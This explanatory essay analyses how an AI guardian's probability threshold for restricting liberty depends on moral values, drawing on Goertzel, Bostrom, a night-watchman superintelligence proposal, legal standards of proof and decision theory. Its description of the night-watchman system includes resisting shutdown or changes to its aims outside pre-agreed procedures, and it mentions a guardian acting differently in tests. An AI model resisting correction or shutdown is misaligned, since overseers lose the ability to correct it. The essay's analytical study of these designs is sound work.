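# How an AI guardian's risk threshold for restricting liberty depends on moral values

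## What is an AI guardian, and what would a risk threshold do in its mandate?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person or government, whose only task is to prevent catastrophe and protect its ability to keep doing so. People would still decide everything else. Writers on the long-term risks of technology have proposed versions of it since at least 2011, usually as a temporary arrangement for a period when new weapons, engineered diseases or rival AI systems could end civilisation.

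A guardian would need a mandate, the written or trained rules that determine what it may do, to whom and on what grounds. Preventing a catastrophe can involve watching people, closing laboratories or forbidding research, so the mandate has to set a restriction threshold, which is how probable a catastrophe must be before the guardian may interfere. A lower threshold would let the guardian stop more catastrophes but would also lead to more false alarms, in which it restricts people when no catastrophe would have followed. Where the threshold should lie depends partly on facts about the danger and partly on moral values, such as how bad it would be for humanity to die out or to live under permanent control.

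### From the AI Nanny to the night watchman

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined an "AI Nanny" about as far above human intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its preset goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its work and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years (Goertzel admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary). It would also be strongly inhibited from taking any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. The AI Nanny's role is broader than a strict guardian's, because Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity.

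Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny rests on five premises. He regards four as empirical and likely: nobody can practicably halt technological progress, progress lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, human institutions are losing the ability to monitor it, and an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to transform the world for the better. The fifth, which he calls a value judgment, is that a permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable. He concedes that the scheme is odious but defends it as one might defend government, as a necessity given what people are like. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the system starts, when nobody could undo the mistake.

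The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the premise about small groups and great damage a more exact form. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

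- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrates the danger of this combination by asking what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics happens to make nuclear bombs hard to build, but the next discovery might lead to a weapon that is easy to build.

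Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The first figure is far short of extinction, but it is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of population. The definition already involves a judgment about how much liberty is worth giving up, and for what, because Bostrom deliberately chose a level of harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic measures that prevention would take. He thought that even people deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

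The drastic measures are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide whether to call the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the entire world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. But he holds that the hypothesis provides a reason for such measures, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say how high that probability would have to be for this reason to outweigh the reasons against the measures.

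Bostrom had states and international institutions in mind. The fullest recent proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would give much of the same work to a single artificial superintelligence (ASI). An alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend) wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of superhuman AI, which has not endorsed the idea. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a concept the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, in which a minimal government only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its monopoly on force. The proposal applies these duties to world politics, assumes that developers have more or less solved alignment, and suggests that the system could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

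The night watchman's main duty would be to keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as genocide or large-scale bioterrorism. National police would still handle ordinary murders. If the night watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the invading army's weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop other developers from training rival superintelligences, or audit those systems closely enough to be sure they would not do what it exists to prevent. The author expects the night watchman to keep improving itself, so it could safely allow others more capable AI over time.

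Some of the night watchman's duties concern the distant future. It would stop any country from claiming large parts of space too early. The author compares such a claim to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada in return for the whole galaxy. The signatories could not have spoken for later generations or understood what they were trading. The night watchman would also guard against other kinds of lock-in, meaning situations that nobody can later change, such as a dictatorship that AI systems enforce. The author adds a ban on extortion in negotiations between countries. One commenter objected that duties like these go well beyond a night watchman's job and would drive away the governments whose consent the plan needs.

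To do all this, the system would have to monitor the world. The author wants "minimally intrusive surveillance" and guesses that it would be enough, since armies are easy to detect and bioterrorists only somewhat harder. The system would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. Another commenter replied that anything able to monitor AI training, limit access to space, prevent surprise attacks and hold a monopoly on force comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, which would itself be an existential risk.

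Neither Goertzel nor the night-watchman post gives a probability at which the machine should act. The post comes closest where it covers training runs that "might" create a rival superintelligence. Almost any large training run has some chance of doing so, and the post does not suggest banning them all.

### Why the mandate would be narrow

Both guardian proposals are meant to give humanity time to reach existential security, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Aird's *What is existential security* (2020) explains that the total risk over the whole future must stay small but need not be zero, which Ord calls an impossible target.

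The long reflection would come next. It would be a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what the best society would be before they commit to anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, now treats it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as one possible version of a wider goal, a society on track for a near-best future even though its people don't yet know what that future is. Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Long reflection*.

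On this view, nobody yet knows which values should shape the future, so a guardian should keep people alive and keep their options open while deciding as little else as possible. The wiki entry also records the objection that reaching existential security would itself take large and irreversible decisions, on matters such as global governance and space. The reflection was supposed to inform these decisions. The restriction threshold is one of them, because somebody has to choose it before the guardian starts work, and so before the debate about values is over.

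### What a threshold has to specify

Companies and regulators face a smaller version of the same problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm for a given type of risk. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A guardian's threshold needs the same elements and others, because it also authorises somebody to restrict people who may have done nothing wrong.

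A complete clause in a mandate might read as follows, with invented numbers: "The guardian may restrict DNA synthesis to licensed providers if it estimates, and an outside panel confirms, that there is more than a 2% chance of an engineered disease killing 15% of humanity within ten years, provided that the restriction would bring the chance below 0.5%." Changing any other part of the clause would change what the 2% figure means.

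How often a threshold permits restrictions depends partly on which event it covers. Every extinction would also count as devastation under Bostrom's 15% mark, but many disasters that pass the mark would leave survivors who could rebuild. The probability of devastation is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and probably much higher, so a 2% threshold for devastation would permit restrictions far more often than a 2% threshold for extinction. It also depends on whether the clause covers each danger separately or all of them together. A hundred independent dangers, each with a probability of 0.9%, would all fall below a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 60%.

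The period over which risk is measured matters as much. A risk of 1% per century is roughly one in ten thousand per year, while a risk of 1% per year compounds to about 63% over a century. Ord points out that at a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would stay above 90%. A guardian's threshold that looks strict for one century may therefore be lax as a permanent rule. If the risk stayed just below the threshold every century, the guardian would never act, and catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. Ord suggests a budget of risk for the entire future, which each generation uses with great care.

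Somebody also has to estimate the risk, and experts can get even well-studied dangers wrong. Bostrom recounts that before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of the risks from AI still highly unreliable, and they warn that thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. A guardian might estimate risks far better than any human expert, but people would then have trouble checking its figures, and the guardian would gain powers on the basis of its own estimates. One remedy is to require human judgment before an estimate leads to a restriction. In a variant of the High-tech Panopticon, Bostrom imagines that a hundred randomly chosen citizens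 watch each suspicious recording, with the names removed, and that the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it worth investigating. Ten in a hundred is a share of votes rather than the probability of a crime, so a mandate that used such a panel would still have to tell its members how probable a crime should seem before they vote yes.

Finally, a threshold applies to a particular restriction. Bostrom's list of measures against biological attack runs from background checks for laboratory staff, through licensing and limits on who may own a DNA synthesiser, to surveillance of the entire population. It would be strange to require the same probability for background checks as for mass surveillance. British nuclear regulation similarly uses more than one threshold. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly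 acceptable below one in a million. The kind of probability also depends on whom the measure restricts. Restricting one person requires an estimate of the chance that this person will attempt an attack, which is the kind of figure Bostrom has in mind when he mentions preemptive incarceration. Building a system of control can also have a different threshold from using it. Bostrom considers keeping mass surveillance on standby, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond while the system would take years to build. The decision to build it would then have to rest on a much vaguer estimate than the decision to switch it on.

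### The probability that triggers a restriction and the risk that remains

The last part of the sample clause requires the restriction to bring the chance below 0.5%, which limits the risk that remains after the guardian intervenes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk managers distinguish an activity's inherent risk, before anyone takes precautions, from the residual risk that remains afterwards. A restriction threshold applies to the risk before the restriction, so it determines when the guardian may step in but not how much good the intervention does.

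Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 5% and the threshold is 2%. One restriction would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.9%, and another, equally burdensome, would lower it by 4.5 points, to 0.5%. The threshold permits both, although the first takes away people's freedom for almost no benefit. The reduction in risk is what justifies a restriction, and a mandate that mentions only the starting probability doesn't take it into account.

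A mandate that limits only the remaining risk has the opposite fault. If the rule is to keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, the guardian must add restrictions until the risk is that low, however harsh they become and however little each new one achieves. Companies usually apply such limits to their own products, which they can drop if they cannot meet the limit, but humanity has no comparable option.

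The remaining risk should also include any danger the guardian itself creates. Bostrom warns that a standby system of mass surveillance amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and Goertzel admits that his AI Nanny might misinterpret its goals. If a restriction cut the disease risk from 5% to 0.5% but added a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk of disaster would fall to about 1.5%. That could still be a large improvement, but it would be three times the figure the guardian might report if it counted only disease.

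### A mandate without a number

A guardian has a risk threshold even if its mandate does not state one. The mandate might only tell it to act against "serious" threats or to use good judgment, and none of the proposals above goes much further than that. But suppose the guardian must decide whether to close all private biology laboratories, and imagine the estimated probability of catastrophe rising from zero to one while other circumstances stay fixed. Presumably the guardian leaves the laboratories open when the probability is zero and closes them when catastrophe is otherwise certain. Its threshold is the probability at which its decision changes. A guardian that would never close them has in effect a threshold above one, and a guardian that would close them on any suspicion at all has a threshold of practically zero.

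The same is true of human decisions. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies which release powerful AI systems "necessarily accept some level of risk", even though most have never stated how much. They read Google's 2018 commitment, to proceed in the face of a material risk only where the benefits substantially outweigh it, as a very vague threshold. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations soon indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance that only ten more years of study could resolve, while Germany might have been building a bomb of its own. Leaders would have had to either accept a 1% risk of ending life on Earth by going ahead with the test or refuse that risk by waiting.

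A threshold based on something easier to measure than probability still implies a probability. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly set their triggers by what a system can do, without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. A guardian could similarly block every training run above a certain size. Whoever chose that size would have decided, knowingly or not, how probable a disaster must be before others lose the freedom to build.

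A guardian's mandate may contain many hidden thresholds, some of them in conflict. If it learned its rules from examples, it might close laboratories at a 3% risk in one country and at 6% in another, or react differently to two descriptions of the same danger. Its developers could find these thresholds by testing it on invented cases in which only the probability varies, provided that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The night-watchman post proposes leaving ambiguities in the rules to a later process of interpretation, but until that process produced an answer, the guardian would still act, or fail to act, at whatever probabilities its training had happened to fix.

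## Why can't the facts alone set the threshold?

Suppose an AI guardian could estimate risks perfectly, and it found a 3% chance that an engineered disease would wipe out humanity this century unless it closed every private biology laboratory. To decide whether to close them, it would still need to judge how bad extinction would be compared with a century of closed laboratories, a comparison that better science could not supply.

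### The break-even probability

A guardian can make two kinds of mistake: it can leave people free when the threat is real, or it can raise a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. If it is real, restricting people makes the outcome better by some amount B, the benefit. If it is not, restricting them makes the outcome worse by some amount C, the cost. On average, restricting does more good than harm when

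p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which restricting and not restricting are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of B to C. The break-even probability is 10% if the benefit is nine times the cost, and 1% if the benefit is 99 times the cost.

The restriction threshold can differ from the break-even probability because the mandate sets the threshold, while the break-even probability follows from a set of values. People who distrust the guardian's estimates might set the threshold higher. But if a mandate is meant to produce the best results on average and the estimates are sound, its threshold should equal the break-even probability.

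Medicine uses the same calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. Here B is the good that treatment does a sick patient and C is the harm it does a healthy one. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* notes that an analysis based on the values of all four possible outcomes is equivalent to one based on a single probability threshold, so researchers can work with the threshold alone. Conversely, anyone who picks 5% as a guardian's threshold and wants the best results on average has in effect judged B to be 19 times C, even if they never considered either.

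### Standards of proof

Criminal courts have to make a similar choice about individuals. *In re Winship* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a 12-year-old boy who was accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook and faced up to six years' confinement. The trial judge thought the boy probably did it but admitted he was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. For juveniles, New York law required only that guilt be more likely than not, so the judge found against him. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for children too. The evidence was the same under both standards, and only the required degree of certainty changed.

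Justice Harlan explained in a concurring opinion that the standard of proof affects how often courts convict the innocent and how often they free the guilty. The choice of standard should therefore reflect how bad each error is. He traced the criminal standard to "a fundamental value determination" by American society that punishing the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty.

Harlan cited a 1968 article by John Kaplan, whose formula appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Under this formula, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. This is the same as the break-even formula, with Di as the cost and Dg as the benefit. According to the notes, the formula does not presuppose utilitarianism, but it does require someone to put numbers on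 outcomes and compare one person's losses with another's.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, juries should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) recounts that Matthew Hale had proposed a ratio of five to one and John Fortescue twenty to one. Those ratios would put the standard at about 83% and 95%.

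For a guardian, failing to act is usually the worse mistake. If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, the break-even probability is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Blackstone's 91% is roughly 9,000 times higher, and the difference comes entirely from the values used in the formula.

People can easily confuse how bad the two errors are with how often they happen. Blackstone may have meant that courts should aim for ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction, but a 91% standard would not reliably produce that ratio. Pi and colleagues discuss another legal scholar's hypothetical pool of 100 defendants, in which a 90% standard would free 68 guilty people for every innocent person convicted. They find the example implausible because its jurors are so bad at recognising guilt, but they accept that the ratio of errors can differ from the ratio of harms.

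A guardian's record would likewise depend on which threats it met. Suppose its threshold is 5% and it meets 100 separate threats, each with a 6% chance of being real. It would restrict people every time, and about 94 of the restrictions would be false alarms. The public might conclude the guardian was incompetent even though its estimates were correct and it had followed its mandate.

Facts alone could not set the threshold even if Blackstone's ratio were treated as a comparison of social costs. Pi and colleagues prefer this treatment, partly because it makes the ratio an empirical claim about what would maximise social welfare, which researchers can investigate. Research could establish how many crimes wrongly acquitted people go on to commit and how long innocent people spend in prison, but not how many burglaries are as bad as one year of wrongful imprisonment. Nobody can add up social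 welfare without answering that question. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars have spent more than half a century exploring whether decision theory can justify the criminal standard, and they still disagree about how desirable the four possible outcomes of a trial are.

A guardian has to predict what people will do, so the law on confining people with mental illness is a closer comparison than criminal law, which judges what somebody has done. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could commit someone to hospital indefinitely, a standard between the ordinary civil one and reasonable doubt. The Court questioned whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was likely to be dangerous. It also reasoned that an individual should not bear as much of the risk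 of error as society when a mistake could hurt the individual much more than the state. Where the danger is a global catastrophe, a mistake could hurt society far more than the individual, so the same reasoning would favour a low threshold.

American courts often quote Blackstone's ratio but refuse to tell juries what percentage it implies. Pi and colleagues describe mock trials in which the psychologists Kagehiro and Stanton varied only the instructions. When the instructions were verbal, jurors found for the plaintiff or prosecution 31% of the time under the weakest standard and 43% under the strictest, even though a stricter standard should make such verdicts rarer. When the instructions gave probabilities instead, jurors did so 66% of the time under the weakest standard and 31% under the strictest. A mandate that asked a human panel for "compelling" evidence of a threat could have the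 same problem as the verbal instructions.

### The standard case

An example can show how much each value judgment matters. In the standard case, the guardian must decide whether to restrict everyone's liberty for one century. A century without catastrophe is worth 1 if people are free and 0.95 if they are restricted, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

Suppose first that the restriction would remove all the risk. A restricted century is then worth 0.95 for certain. A free century is worth 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, so its expected value is 1 − p. The two values are equal when p is 5%. The formula gives the same answer with B = 0.95 and C = 0.05.

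Real restrictions would leave some risk. If this one removed 90% of it, catastrophe would still happen with probability 0.1p, and a restricted century would be worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.1p) on average. That equals 1 − p when p is about 5.5%. Less effective restrictions need a much higher probability to justify them:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.5% |
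| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 72% |

In the standard case, a measure that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% would be worth taking only if the risk were above 72%, because it removes only 2% of the risk. A measure that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5% removes 90% of it, which lowers the threshold to 5.5%, but a 5% risk still falls just short.

The figures 1, 0.95 and 0 are value judgments. The scale is arbitrary, and scores of 0, −1 and −20 would give the same thresholds, because the formula depends only on the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes. The judgment that affects the threshold is that losing a century of freedom is one-twentieth as bad as losing everything the scale counts. Someone who valued restricted life at 0.99 would have a break-even probability of 1% for a fully effective restriction, and someone who valued it at 0.8 would have one of 20%. If restricted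 life stayed at 0.95 but catastrophe was scored at −9, because it also destroyed everything later generations might have had, the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%.

Facts bear on these scores. Historians can study how people lived under intense surveillance, economists can estimate what a ban on research would cost, and biologists can estimate how many people would survive an epidemic. But two people could agree on every such finding and still choose 0.99 and 0.8, because one of them cares more about being able to live unwatched. Asking people how much risk they would accept to keep their freedom only establishes what they value. Somebody would still have to decide whose answers count and how to combine them.

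### Could the guardian just report the probability?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"), Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot leave such judgments to other people, though they have long hoped to. Others had already pointed out that scientists use values when they choose what to study, and that they have personal biases. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science, and that bias is a fault to minimise, so Rudner wanted an argument about the scientific method itself.

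Rudner's argument starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. That judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner saw the same judgment in statistics, where researchers commonly accept a 5% or 1% risk of a certain kind of error without a rigid theoretical reason for either figure. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked.

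Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgment, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor may want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence that the vaccine was safe might be good enough for monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who either accepted or rejected that hypothesis would fail the doctor or the vet. If the scientist instead reported the probability that it was safe, the doctor and the vet could each decide by their own values.

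Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, it would be hard to put into practice, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his own account, but they would not support the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

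Even if Jeffrey was right about scientists, a guardian must make value judgments because it acts. Like the doctor, it has to decide what to do, and Jeffrey never suggested that the doctor could do that without values. His solution also depends on the doctor and the vet being free to make different choices, whereas a guardian's restrictions would often apply to everyone. If it closed the world's private laboratories, the closure would also bind people who think the danger doesn't justify it.

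The guardian's designers could try to restore Jeffrey's division of labour by having the guardian report probabilities and an elected body decide. Humans would then make the value judgment, as many people would prefer, but the body would still need a threshold, and it might have only hours to vote. A more practical arrangement is to write the threshold into the mandate in advance, so that the guardian only has to compare its estimate with that number. The people who write the mandate are then responsible for the values.

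Even then, some value judgments may remain in the estimate. The guardian has to decide when to stop investigating, which models to trust, and how to reduce a range of possible answers to a result it can compare with the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an AI developer could compare the threshold with either its average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose a guardian's average estimate is 3% and the upper end is 12%. With a 5% threshold, it would leave people free if it used the average and restrict them if it used the upper end. If the upper end were always four times the average, using it would have the same effect as using the average and lowering the threshold to 1.25%. The mandate could prescribe one method, but choosing that method would also mean deciding how to trade false alarms against missed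 catastrophes.

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She accepts that critics rightly faulted his argument, but holds that advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons, such as the form in which they have to communicate their results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a similar problem in AI research, using a challenge in which models scored low at predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make public policy less effective, and wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could harm the people it is meant to help. The paper holds that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgments. A guardian that tried to predict who would attempt an attack would have to weigh similar risks before trusting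 its predictions.

### When the probability itself is in dispute

So far we have assumed that everyone accepts the same value for p. There is no agreed value for the most important threats. Catastrophes that would end civilisation have no track record from which to calculate a frequency, so any estimate of p depends on an argument that may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

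P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers would still not be retracted.

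The correction matters mainly when the stated probability is very low. As Ord and colleagues point out, it might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but it would turn 10% into only about 10.001%. How much it matters to a guardian therefore depends on the threshold. At the standard case's 5%, the guardian would make the same decision whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million. At a threshold of 0.01%, small doubts can change the decision. If there is a 1% chance that a safety argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error alone contributes a risk of 0.05%. That is five times the threshold, so the guardian would have to restrict the activity even if the argument put the risk near zero. A second argument, equally reliable and entirely independent, would cut this contribution to 0.0005%. Several copies of one AI system checking each other's work would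 probably not achieve this, because they could all make the same mistake.

Experts also disagree widely about risks that are not tiny. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Most of these people had chosen to work on such risks because they thought them serious, so their estimates may well be higher than those of other experts. The participants in an earlier forecasting tournament included domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of participants' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

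Estimates of the risk vary so widely partly because they rest on long arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence with six transitions, in which a hazardous use of AI has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step needs its own evidence. Someone who gave each transition an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, would put the chance of the whole sequence at 26%. Someone who gave each a 50% chance would put it at 1.6%. These two people disagree only moderately about each step, but they are on opposite sides of a 5% threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction or to offer a universal safety threshold. A researcher can decline to do so, but a guardian that took no action because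 it had no estimate would in practice be leaving people free.

### Telling the two disagreements apart

A dispute about whether to restrict people can be about the probability of catastrophe, the threshold or both. Suppose two people oppose a restriction that would remove all the risk. One thinks the probability is 2% and would restrict people above 5%. The other thinks it is 25% but would restrict them only above 40%, because they think a century under the guardian's control would be 40% as bad as catastrophe. Good evidence that the probability was 30% would persuade the first person to support the restriction, but not the second. A persuasive argument that surveillance is less oppressive than it sounds might persuade only the second, by lowering their threshold below 25%.

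People who share values can also disagree about policy. If everyone at the 2026 summit accepted the values in the standard case, and a restriction would remove 10% of the risk, the break-even probability would be about 34%. Those who put the risk at 50% would support the restriction, and those who put it at 14% would oppose it. If the restriction would remove 90% of the risk, both groups would support it, even though they still disagreed about the risk.

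The simplest way to separate the two questions is to ask people what they would do at several stipulated probabilities before asking which probability they believe. This will not separate them perfectly, because people's values can also affect what they count as a catastrophe, and therefore their estimate of p. Some respondents at the summit did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, even if AI systems made the decisions. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Two people who expected the same future could therefore report different probabilities of catastrophe. A mandate has to define the catastrophe before anyone, human or machine, estimates its probability.

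Better evidence could bring people's estimates of the risk together without bringing their thresholds any closer. Suppose everyone believed a guardian that announced an 8% risk, which a restriction would remove entirely. Someone who valued restricted life at 0.95 would want the guardian to act, while someone who valued it at 0.8 would want the guardian to wait until the risk passed 20%.

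## How much does attitude to risk change the threshold?

In the standard case, a guardian that restricts people swaps a gamble for a sure thing. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the two are equally good on average, but many people would prefer the sure thing, so they might want the guardian to restrict people at a lower risk.

Economists use the term "risk aversion" for two reasons for avoiding a gamble. One is diminishing marginal utility, where each further gain adds less to wellbeing than the one before. A person who refuses to bet a year's salary on a coin toss, double or nothing, may think that losing it would hurt more than a second salary would help. The other is risk aversion proper, which means giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. People can be risk averse in this sense even when each further gain is worth as much as the last. Diminishing marginal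 utility affects how the guardian scores each outcome, while risk aversion proper affects how it combines those scores with probabilities.

### Diminishing marginal utility and the price of a ban

A guardian might have to forbid a technology that would make everyone vastly richer. How much people would lose from the ban depends on how much great wealth adds to a life. Economists often describe this with a formula called constant-relative-risk-aversion utility:

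u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, ū is a constant that fixes how good life is compared with death, and death scores 0. γ controls how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and when γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

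For any coefficient above 1, these shrinking additions never sum to more than a fixed total, so wellbeing has an upper limit no matter how much people consume. At a coefficient of 1 or below, there is no limit, and enough wealth could make life a thousand or a million times better than it is now. A person who believes that should be willing to take enormous risks to gain that wealth.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Each of his answers is also a threshold for a guardian with the same values. If the benefits justify a risk of at most 4.9%, the guardian would be right to forbid the technology when the risk is higher, provided that the ban removed the whole risk and deprived people of nothing except those benefits.

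In his main model, AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date and discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. People have a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. Jones chose ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, whatever the coefficient. That figure comes from what Americans give up to reduce their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to someone who consumes about $40,000. He also tried two more generous assumptions about AI, that it would halve ordinary mortality or that it would deliver infinite consumption at once. The highest acceptable risks of extinction were:

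| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The ceiling explains why infinite consumption makes so little difference at the higher coefficients. At a coefficient of 2, life today scores 6 and the best possible life scores 7. Moving everyone from today's standard of living to the ceiling forever would therefore justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half that improvement anyway, after discounting, so the cutoff is 7.1%.

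With 10% growth and a coefficient of 2, the threshold is 4.9%, almost the same as in the standard case. In both cases, the loss from a ban is about one-twentieth of the loss from extinction. But Jones counted only the material loss. If people's resentment at losing freedom also made life under a ban 5% worse, the threshold would rise to about 9.7%.

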